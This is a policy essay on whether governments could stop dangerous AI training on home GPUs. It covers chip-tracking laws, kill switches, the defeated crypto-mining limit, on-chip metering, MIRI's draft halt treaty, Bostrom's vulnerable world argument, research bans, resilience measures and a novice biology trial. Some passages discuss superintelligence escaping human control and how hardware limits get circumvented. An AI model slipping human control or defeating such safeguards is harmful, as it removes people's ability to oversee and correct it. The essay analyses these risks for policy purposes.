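Nvidia's tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, monitors more than 100,000 data center GPUs. It estimates their location from server data and communication delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). Nvidia gave no start date.

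### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking for exported data center chips. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, are leading the Chip Security Act in the House. The first version (Office of Bill Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every chip the bill covered.

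The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026. A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro on charges of diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

That June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) proposed adding a softer version to the annual defense bill. The Commerce Department would have 210 days to report on which mechanisms are practical and a year to issue a final rule. Exporters might be able to comply without any mechanism in the chip itself, through regular audits at the customer's site or statements from a trusted American company that all the chips are accounted for. The department would also review possible improvements, including protection against tampering, and could require them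 later.

The June text exempts consumer cards because it excludes products that are not designed or marketed for data centers. It also excludes every chip inside the United States, so a gaming card in an American home is exempt on both grounds. A related amendment by Representative Brian Mast, on the House Rules Committee website, has the same exclusion for products not meant for data centers. Neither exclusion depends on performance, so a future gaming card that could train a dangerous model would stay exempt as long as its maker designed and sold it for games.

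Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on December 3, 2026, to attach the act and two other bills to the defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). His was the last approval the sponsors needed. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking equipment. The measures have a good chance of becoming law because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, but they had not become law as of December 5.

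In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Foster later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad supports his account, at least for tracking by software.

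### Kill switches and backdoors

Nvidia objects much more strongly to any feature that would let an outsider turn off a chip. In an August 2025 blog post, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that hospitals, airports and banks depend on GPUs, and that a kill switch would give hackers and hostile governments a single weakness to attack. He compared the switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Unlike a phone's remote-wipe feature, which owners can choose to turn on, a switch in the silicon could not be removed by the owner.

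Reber's historical example was the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in 1993 for encrypting phone calls. The government would have kept copies of the keys so that police could listen in with legal permission. A researcher found a serious flaw the following year, and the government abandoned the plan after few people bought phones with the chip.

The dispute also affects sales, because foreign customers who suspect that Washington can disable their data centers have a good reason to buy from someone else. A few days before Reber's post, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained tracking or remote shutdown features. Nvidia said the chip did not.

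Supporters of the Chip Security Act can answer that it doesn't require a kill switch. The June text states that nothing in it directs the department to require one, or to require geofencing (limiting a chip to certain places) or physical changes to hardware for location checks. A location check doesn't have to be secret, and it can report a smuggled chip without being able to stop it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) presents the bill as a way to keep exported chips away from the Chinese military.

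Advocates of stronger controls instead propose publishing the security processor's design so that outsiders could look for flaws, and requiring several governments to agree before anyone could disable a chip. Ansari points out that nobody has worked out the details of such shared control.

The first reply is convincing for exported data center chips, where knowing a chip's location is useful in itself. Knowing the location doesn't help with home training, because the owner is allowed to have the card at home. A control on home training would have to slow or stop the computation, or report it to someone who could, and Nvidia's objections fully apply to such a control.

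### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In 2021, Nvidia tried to stop people from using its consumer graphics cards to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which meant repeating a published calculation as fast as possible for a chance to earn coins. Miners were buying so many cards that gamers struggled to find one at a normal price. The RTX 3060, released that February, detected the calculation and limited it to about half speed. Nvidia also sold separate cards for miners. It said the chip, the firmware and the driver (the software that lets a computer use the card) worked together to prevent anyone from removing the limit. In May, it extended the limit to most of its other new gaming cards.

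The first version of Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining with its graphics cards failed within about three weeks. Nvidia strengthened it, but miners had recovered about 70 percent of the cards' full mining speed by August 2021, and they recovered all of it in May 2022. That September, Ethereum switched to a system that doesn't use mining, which removed the main reason for the limit.

This is partly encouraging for hardware-level controls, because a single company put a new restriction on most of its gaming cards within three months, without a law. But the limit was fully effective for only a short time, while graphics cards stay in use for years. Ethereum mining was also an easier target than AI would be, because all miners had to run the same calculation. And even a lasting limit that halved training speed would let someone finish a 90-day job in 180 days.

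Miners also had a strong financial motive to defeat the limit, and once a few succeeded, thousands of others could benefit. Fewer people would have a reason to remove a control on dangerous training. But if the control also blocked harmless projects, ordinary hobbyists might do much of the work of removing it for them.

A more motivated company could build stronger controls. Microsoft's Xbox One game console, released in 2013, resisted software pirates for more than a decade even though its owners had physical access to it. But a console can block all software that its maker hasn't approved. A graphics card can't use that rule because it also has to run programs its owner writes.

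### Judging a computation from inside the chip

A limit on linking chips does not stop someone who needs only one machine. An expiring license could stop that machine, but the licensing authority would need a reason to refuse a renewal. It could base that decision on how much the chip has computed or on what it has computed.

A simple limit on total operations that never interrupted gamers would also allow a full 90-day training run. Four hours of games a day can use up to 5 × 10²⁰ operations a year on a top graphics card, while the training run takes about 3 × 10²⁰ on the same card.

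Counting only the operations that multiply matrices (grids of numbers) would work better. Modern gaming cards have special circuits for this, which AI relies on heavily and games use for a smaller part of their work, such as sharpening the picture. Running a downloaded model takes about two operations per weight per token, so someone who put a million tokens a day through a 40-billion-weight model would use about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations a year. That is a tenth of the 90-day training run, so an allowance between the two would leave most personal use unaffected.

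This is probably the most workable limit on quantity for a home machine. It would still interrupt students training their own models, scientists running simulations and anyone whose AI assistant reads documents all day. As algorithms improved, the limit would also have to fall, eventually below the level of ordinary use.

Ansari describes research on recognizing AI training from its use of power, memory and networks. A classifier distinguished training from other work with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. But nobody had systematically tested it on users trying to disguise their work. Even a perfect classifier would only show that someone was training a model, which is legal and usually harmless.

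The arithmetic doesn't reveal the purpose. To process text, a chip turns each token into a list of numbers, x, and multiplies it by a grid of weights, W, to get

y = Wx.

A model repeats this step through many layers, with some simple operations in between. During training, the chip also calculates an error signal, δ, for each layer and uses it to adjust the weights:

W ← W − ηδxᵀ,

where η sets the size of the adjustment and xᵀ is the same list of numbers written as a row. If someone trains a model on chess games, and then trains another of the same design on virus genomes, the chip performs the same multiplications and additions in the same order. Only the numbers are different. Those numbers mean little without the table that matches tokens to pieces of text, and the chip doesn't need that table to do the calculation. Token 4,217 could stand for "virus" in one model and "violin" in another.

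A control could screen the original text instead, which would add little computation. In the earlier example, an H100 used about 3 × 10²¹ operations to fine-tune a 40-billion-weight model on 13 billion tokens. A screening model with a billion weights could process the same tokens with about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than 1 percent as many. It could probably detect a collection of papers on dangerous viruses, but it would find little evidence that a model was being trained to carry out cyberattacks, because a model can learn much of that skill from ordinary code.

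If the results of this screening stayed on the machine, owners would lose little privacy, but anyone wrongly blocked could appeal only by handing over the files. If the machines reported suspicious jobs to the authorities, they would be surveillance devices in millions of homes.

FlexHEG could allow training only with approved code and data, without evaluating their content. The security processor could calculate a short digital fingerprint of the material and check it against a list of approved fingerprints. An AI company could submit its training data for approval before a large run, but a home user's photographs and notes would never be on such a list, and their fingerprints would change with every edit. Requiring approval for all training would therefore ban most amateur work in practice.

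Any version with licenses would also depend on the authority keeping its private key secret, because anyone who stole it could license any chip. In Petrie's design, the matching public key is stored in the chip's permanent memory, so the authority could not simply send out a new one after a theft.

Hardware protections have often failed, too. Researchers repeatedly found serious weaknesses in SGX, Intel's system for isolating sensitive programs from the rest of a computer. Ansari accepts that no chip will be completely tamper-proof and suggests aiming for chips that show evidence of tampering, much as international nuclear inspectors rely on seals. That standard is sensible for a data center that inspectors can visit, but someone with a card at home could work on it for months without anyone checking the seal.

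### The case for acting early

The best argument for building controls into chips now is that few companies make advanced chips. According to Ansari, fewer than two dozen factories produced them as of 2023, and TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominated the business. Even fewer companies design the most powerful GPUs. A government that persuaded or compelled those companies could put a control into nearly every new card, which no rule for shops or websites could do. Ansari thinks this opportunity is shrinking as more countries try to build their own chip industries.

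The work would also take a long time. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering needs 18 months to four years of development and another four years to become widespread. If companies started in December 2026, metering would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The cost of a $100 million training run would fall to $10,000 in early 2033 if efficiency improved 4.5-fold a year, and in 2030 if it improved 15-fold. Starting now might therefore be just early enough if efficiency improves at the slower rate, but waiting until someone had trained a dangerous model at home would be too late.

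For this reason, a government might ask companies to include the circuits now and decide later whether to use them. The security blocks would take up less than 1 percent of the chip. FlexHEG would suit this approach because its rules can be changed after the chip is made.

But attackers could still find an unused off switch, and buyers would have to trust every future government not to misuse it. Foreign customers might refuse such cards. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objections to the three export bills. A control on ordinary gaming cards would give Chinese companies another reason to develop their own. Some already sell gaming cards, though they are slower than Nvidia's. The June text of the Chip Security Act addresses a similar problem with data center chips by letting the Commerce Department waive the act's requirements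 if foreign chips that don't meet them become common enough.

There is a strong case for starting early with data center chips, because they could already enforce useful rules, such as staying in an approved country or reporting a very large training run. Gaming cards still lack a rule that would stop dangerous training without stopping most other training. A reliable counter of matrix operations would be a cautious first step, since it could record heavy use without inspecting anyone's files or shutting anything down. The owner could keep the readings private unless a court ordered their release. The counter would still only help investigators who already had a suspect.

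## Limiting ownership of chips and research into efficiency

If a home computer can't distinguish dangerous training from harmless training, governments could still try to keep home computers too weak to train dangerous models. They would have to limit how many powerful chips people own and stop research that reduces the computing power needed for training.

The strongest supporters of this approach worry less about misuse than about superintelligence, AI that is much smarter than people at all mental tasks. They expect anyone who builds it with current methods to lose control of it, which they think could kill everyone. It would then make little difference whether the builder was a company, an army or a well-meaning hobbyist.

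### A draft treaty to halt AI development

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to superintelligence development until researchers knew how to build it safely, which might take decades. If a country refused to join, members could impose sanctions and then disrupt its AI development by other means.

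The treaty would ban training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and the coalition's technical staff would first review the code and data. Smaller runs would need no permission. The treaty would also ban adding more than 10²³ operations of training to an existing model. Scher and colleagues set this limit because they think it is too late to stop people using the open-weight models already in circulation.

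The treaty would also require owners to keep any linked group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these groups. People could keep smaller ones at home. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone just under the cap could therefore train without the required approval, but would need about two years to reach the forbidden size. Someone with a single H100 could train for 90 days without needing approval.

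These limits are safe only as long as models trained below them are harmless. Scher and colleagues accept an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so the cap on chips would have to fall just as fast. Starting from 16 H100s, it would reach a single H100 in two and a half years and a top gaming card, which has about a tenth of an H100's speed, in a little over four and a half. They write that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They don't know whether governments could monitor those computers, and they call doing so "certainly not morally desirable."

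The proposed treaty is meant to stop research into efficiency before the cap has to cover home computers. It would restrict work on training methods that need much less computing, training spread across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips and ways of making them. It could also cover consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it didn't advance AI's general abilities.

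Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggest a lower cap of about eight unmonitored H100s per person. In the If Anyone Builds It piece *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, they argue that it is safer to set the limit too low, which would hold back a few people's interesting projects, than too high, which would kill everyone. They also want a research ban, because people could learn enough from studying existing language models to invent algorithms that need far fewer chips.

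*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that tracking the most advanced chips would have few side effects, since an H100 needs the power and cooling of a data center and is tens to thousands of times faster at AI work than a standard computer. But that comparison is with ordinary processors, and graphics cards are much faster. About 80 top gaming cards, costing less than $200,000, would match the cap of eight H100s. Hardly anyone owns that many, so the cap would affect few gamers today. But if gaming cards improved as quickly as AI chips have recently, eight of them would reach the cap in about six years.

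### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more general argument, which doesn't depend on superintelligence, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He asked what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the method secret or removed all the materials, and some people would have used it. The world avoided this only because a real nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make.

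Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless governments become far better at policing and at cooperating with each other. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade. He argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim that it is true.

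The part of the argument that applies to desktop training has three premises: destruction becomes easy, many people gain the means to cause it, and some of them are willing to do so.

No AI model is known to make destruction that easy. Fifteen percent of the world's population is more than 1.2 billion people, while New York's definition of catastrophic risk starts at just over fifty deaths or injuries. A model that helped someone kill hundreds would justify regulation without making the world vulnerable in Bostrom's sense. The world might become vulnerable if a model helped amateurs make a pathogen capable of killing billions, but they would still have to do the laboratory work. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making it steadily easier for small groups to cause mass destruction.

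The premise that many people would have the means is more plausible, since one person could publish a dangerous model for everyone else to use. Users would still need whatever skills and materials the attack required.

There is good evidence that some people would be willing. Bostrom points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the terrorist group Al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. Suppose N people have the means, a share p of them try to cause a catastrophe, and each attempt succeeds with probability s. The expected number of successes is Nps, and if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one is about

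1 − e^(−Nps).

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy, but the argument depends heavily on how often attempts fail. If ten million people were capable and one in a million of them were willing, there would be ten attempts. A catastrophe would be almost certain if every attempt worked, but the chance would be about 10 percent if only one in a hundred did.

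MIRI's argument depends on whether superintelligence would escape human control and whether a home machine could ever train it. The argument applies even without malice, since an optimistic hobbyist could build superintelligence by mistake.

Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world. Halting all technological development would itself be a catastrophe, though it could make sense to hold back particularly dangerous inventions. One of his examples is to have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesizer. Changing people's motives would help little, because even a few remaining attackers could be too many. The other two ways are much stronger policing within countries and much stronger cooperation between them, which is needed because one country that refused to police its citizens could endanger everyone else.

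In Bostrom's most extreme example of policing, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. Software flags suspicious behavior to officers, who can intervene before an attack. Bostrom calculates that at $140 per person each year, the system would cost less than 1 percent of the world's economic output. Governments might have to build the system in advance, because a dangerous discovery could spread within days. Bostrom concedes that even an unused system would make oppression more likely, and doesn't say whether the benefits would outweigh the harms.

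Training a dangerous model looks much the same on camera as training any other model, so cameras would not make it much easier to recognize. An officer might learn a person's purpose from their messages, but someone who released a dangerous model by accident would have written no incriminating messages.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also includes any AI that could plan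 and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It is much broader than the definition in MIRI's treaty, which covers only AI capable of destroying humanity.

The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet department had written safety rules. People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty."

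The bill would also ban any system with one of six "precursor" traits, defined as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. Two of the six are the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen argues that this would outlaw models already in use. Schlangen's best evidence is that the sponsors said in their press release that today's models can do both. The penalties would cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

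The charge is convincing for hacking, given what the sponsors said. For research, whether it holds depends on what "automate" means. METR found that AI was probably speeding up Anthropic's research considerably, but in Epoch AI's test, models did not manage a whole research project well on their own. The sponsors may also want the bill to cover current models, since they favor a pause. Their summary says the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so companies might keep some of these models in modified form.

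The precursor ban would cover possession as well as development, so it could affect people at home. Read literally, it would make it a crime to knowingly keep an open-weight model with one of the six traits. The police would rarely know who had a copy, as with New Jersey's ban on possessing gun files.

The sponsors' summary mentions no cap on chip ownership and no ban on efficiency research. If training kept getting cheaper, the ban on advanced AI would become harder to enforce each year. But pausing advanced AI would also remove much of the money and motive for making training more efficient.

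Like the DNA screening bills, the bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. Casar said in November that a narrower bill against AI that builds better AI would be an important priority for the next Congress. Such a bill could slow efficiency research more directly by limiting the use of AI to do it.

### Surveillance, abuse of power and the right to compute

The most serious objection to these plans is that governments could misuse the powers the plans would give them. Bostrom acknowledges that better surveillance could help dictators survive and make ordinary people afraid to say or do anything unusual. A world government could be worse, because people living under a bad one would have nowhere else to go and no better government to point to.

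Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They argue that the present course is more dangerous, because if someone managed to build superintelligence and control it, between one and ten people might end up with unrivaled power. This argument is reasonable if superintelligence is close, but if it is far away or impossible, governments would have gained the new powers without needing them.

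A long halt would also hurt research. Cheaper training helps universities, hospitals and poorer countries build models that only rich companies can afford now. MIRI's treaty would let them keep working on medical uses, but they would no longer benefit from new general-purpose methods.

The US Constitution would make home inspections difficult. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police needed a warrant to use a heat sensor to check a house for marijuana grow lamps. Scanning for the heat of a running computer would raise the same problem. If the government took people's chips, it would probably have to pay for them.

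Restrictions on research papers would face First Amendment challenges. Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside the government. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979, the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide. A ban on papers about efficient training would be harder to defend, because far more people use that knowledge for harmless purposes.

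Some states are moving to protect computing from such restrictions. Montana's governor signed a "right to compute" law on April 16, 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). It was the first in the world, according to James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*, which supports such laws. Under Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025), government restrictions on owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. Under Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025), that interest must be of the highest order and impossible to achieve by less restrictive means.

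Preventing mass deaths would surely count as a compelling interest. The state would have more trouble showing that a cap on chips was necessary before anyone had trained a dangerous model at home, especially if it hadn't tried registration first. But Montana's law can't block a federal cap, because valid federal law overrides state law, and a later Montana legislature could repeal the state's law. The law mainly stops Montana's state and local governments from acting early.

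### Whether governments could stop efficiency research

Companies do efficiency research to save money, so no obvious boundary separates the work that a ban would target from ordinary engineering. A method that cut Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure by 10 percent would save the company about $1 billion a quarter. Some techniques that reduce the cost of training also let phones run models on less battery power, and chips that multiply matrices quickly are also useful for graphics and scientific simulations.

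The experiments can also be small. In 2017, eight researchers introduced the transformer after training their largest version on eight chips for three and a half days. That took about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, one five-hundredth of the level at which MIRI's treaty would require approval. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computing needed for a given result to about a seventh, equal to nearly two years of normal progress. A limit on chips would not have prevented this research, so a ban has to apply to the researchers themselves.

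Under the treaty, governments would interview researchers, track where they worked, place auditors in some organizations and reward whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. A government could monitor a group that size. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions more have basic technical knowledge.

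Supporters can reply that a ban doesn't have to stop everyone. Most researchers want to obey the law and keep a salary, so ending the funding and publication of efficiency research would drive many of them into other work. A hobbyist with a good idea would also lack the money to test it at scale, and some of the most valuable improvements show their full benefit only in large training runs.

Nuclear research is an imperfect precedent for limiting research into AI efficiency. Physicists can publish basic research on lasers even though some of it might one day make uranium easier to enrich, and governments step in when someone tries to build the enrichment equipment. AI has no comparable gap between an idea and its use, because a programmer can apply a better training method soon after reading about it.

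AI systems can now do part of this research too. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models could not obviously help much with creating superintelligence, so their treaty concentrates on training. They warned that once models could substantially automate AI development, governments would also have to control how people used them, which would be more intrusive than controlling training alone. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that the world is now closer to that point. A treaty written today might therefore have to require monitoring of what people ask AI to do, as well as what they train.

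Even a ban that some people evade could delay desktop training by several years. The table shows how long the price of a $100 million training run would take to fall to $10,000, assuming that hardware would improve 1.49-fold a year without a ban. Halving the pace means that each improvement takes twice as long.

| Effect of the ban | Algorithms would otherwise gain 3-fold a year | Algorithms would otherwise gain 10-fold a year |
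|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 years | 3.4 years |
| Halves the pace of algorithms only | 9.7 years | 5.9 years |
| Halves the pace of algorithms and hardware | 12.3 years | 6.8 years |
| Stops algorithms, but hardware continues | 23 years | 23 years |

Governments could use the extra time to put other measures in place. Ansari cites an estimate that usage meters on chips would take about five and a half to eight years to become widespread. In the slower case, a ban that halved the pace of progress in both algorithms and hardware would leave time for the meters to spread and for many older cards to wear out. In the faster case, the meters might still arrive too late. Bostrom argues more generally that a short delay to a technology is valuable if it lets protection arrive before the danger.

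However, most countries with good researchers would have to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A halt by both countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years before another country caught up. If researchers continued in secret, governments would also find it harder to tell how little computing power training required.

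### What would justify a permanent ban

A permanent ban would be right only if a model that people could eventually train at home could do harm that nobody could contain afterward. Governments would also have to keep nearly every country inside the ban for decades, through elections, wars and changes of leader, and do less damage with their new powers than the models would have done.

The opponents would be right if home-trained models never became that dangerous, or if society could limit the harm by other means. They would also be right if a ban could not slow the research much, since people would then lose their freedom and still face the danger.

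Misuse alone does not yet justify a permanent ban, because no published evidence shows that a model small enough to train at home could help one person devastate civilization. A test showing that amateurs could do so with a small model would greatly strengthen the case for a ban.

The case based on superintelligence depends on predictions about a machine nobody has built. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents who had published at top AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at all tasks. Someone who accepts that figure could reasonably support a long halt on the largest training runs. To justify controls on home computers, they would also have to believe that a home computer could one day train such an AI.

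Registering large groups of chips is easier to defend than a research ban or home inspections. It would affect few private individuals and could help governments enforce a halt if they later agreed on one. The cap should stay well above what an ordinary household owns, even if that means it eventually stops being useful.

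## Defenses that do not depend on stopping the training

Chip controls, screening and research bans are meant to keep people from training or obtaining a dangerous model. A government can also assume that some people will get one and try to limit the harm they do with it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this societal adaptation and defines it as reducing the expected harm from AI while taking as given which capabilities exist and how widely they have spread. The same distinction exists in climate policy between cutting emissions and building flood defenses.

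One framework divides the path from an AI capability to harm into five stages: someone develops the capability, it spreads, someone uses it harmfully, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Rules on training and release act on the first two stages. Adaptation acts on the other three, by avoiding harmful use, defending against the initial harm or remedying the damage. For example, if a criminal uses a model to write emails that trick a company's employees into giving access to its files, the company can avoid some attacks by making employees' contact details harder to find. It can defend itself by teaching employees to recognize such emails and by letting very few of them open sensitive files. It can also limit the damage from a theft by planting false documents among the real ones, which makes the stolen files less useful to buyers.

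The table applies the same scheme to two larger attacks:

| | Cyberattack on a power grid | Release of a dangerous pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Detect intruders early and prosecute attackers across borders | Screen DNA orders and track dangerous materials |
| Defend | Find and repair software flaws first | Detect outbreaks early and distribute protective equipment |
| Remedy | Backup power, practiced repairs and compensation | Treatments and quickly produced vaccines |

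Bernardi and colleagues argue that controls on capability become less practical as training gets cheaper. A rule about a fixed level of capability has to cover more developers every year. It might one day have to cover individual citizens, and they consider regulating that many people impractical and undesirable. They cite a 2024 count of 56 models, trained by 29 organizations, that used more compute than GPT-3. As the number of developers grows, more of them will leave out safeguards, and some will work in countries that don't require any. Rules that cover only the few most advanced developers could stay practical for longer, but society would still have to adapt to everyone else's models.

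This view has gained support since 2024. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) added societal resilience as a fourth main area of research, because preventing harm at the source had not been enough. The practical work is less advanced, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts as "uneven and largely untested." Researchers are also still working out how to measure a society's resilience, which the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) aims to do.

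### The interval before a capability spreads

Society has some time to adapt between a capability's appearance at a leading company and its wider spread. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls this period an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She agrees that AI could make it much easier to attack power grids or engineer pathogens. But she thinks that trying to keep models with these capabilities away from everyone indefinitely would fail and would do a lot of damage to freedom.

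Her reason, much like that of Bernardi and colleagues, is that a rule about a fixed capability has to reach more people as training gets cheaper. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

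The interval could last two to eight years for a $100 million training run if the weights stay secret, but it is much shorter if someone publishes the weights of a similar model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found that the best open-weight models it tested performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months in 2025. The largest open-weight models don't fit on an ordinary desktop, but an attacker can rent a server to run them.

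Some defenses can be ready within a few months, but others take longer. A company can often repair a single software flaw within weeks. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days, but testing and approval took until December 2020. Replacing the old computer systems in a country's hospitals would take years. Slow projects like that have to begin before anyone has demonstrated the dangerous capability, or rely on companies keeping their model weights secret for longer.

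Toner wants to lengthen the interval. Companies could delay open releases of particularly dangerous capabilities, and better testing could reveal those capabilities sooner. For cybersecurity, she suggests using the time to educate the operators of essential services, build new defensive tools and plan for recovery. For biology, her suggestions include stockpiling protective equipment, improving disease monitoring and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens at once. She offers these as illustrations, since she is not an expert in either field.

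The events of 2026 show how little time defenders can have after a warning. In April, AISI found some of the largest jumps in AI hacking ability since it began testing when it evaluated Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June, leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. It also reports that political infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* (2026) urges every organization that uses business software to strengthen its defenses, ideally within a few months.

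Two Princeton computer scientists, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, make a similar case for resilience in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They are wary of what they call extraordinary interventions, which restrict people before anyone has shown that harm will occur, put the burden on toolmakers instead of attackers, or bypass the normal process of making laws. They would accept modest measures such as testing models before release, which could give defenders time to prepare. But they think restricting access can gain only a few months while open-weight models are so close behind the leading models, and that governments would need ever stricter rules to gain more.

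Kapoor and Narayanan also warn against relying on restrictions alone, because "a single technical breakthrough that makes models cheaper to train" could suddenly defeat them. Desktop training would be such a breakthrough, and a country that had relied only on restrictions would have no other defense. They concede that resilience needs many agencies, companies and local institutions to work together, which the American government has not done well. This is a serious weakness in their case, because protecting hospitals from hackers requires thousands of hospitals to act, whereas an export rule requires only one department.

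### What a biological attacker needs besides a model

Someone with a harmful plan from an AI model still has to obtain materials, use specialized equipment and carry out delicate laboratory work. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend adding checks at those steps now, such as better screening of DNA orders, tracking of dangerous materials and tests in which trusted experts look for gaps. These checks work the same way whether the plan came from a company's model, a home-trained model or a textbook.

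Experiments can test how much protection the laboratory work itself provides. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial so far, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Participants worked alone in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus.

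The participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions except safety training. The AI models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions turned off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Only four participants with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) finished the three main tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. Biologists had predicted 27 percent and experienced forecasters 12 percent. Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

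The AI group did somewhat better on other measures. In that group, 69 percent completed the basic task of growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group, and members generally got further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made no difference or even slightly reduced the chance of success, but it probably didn't triple it.

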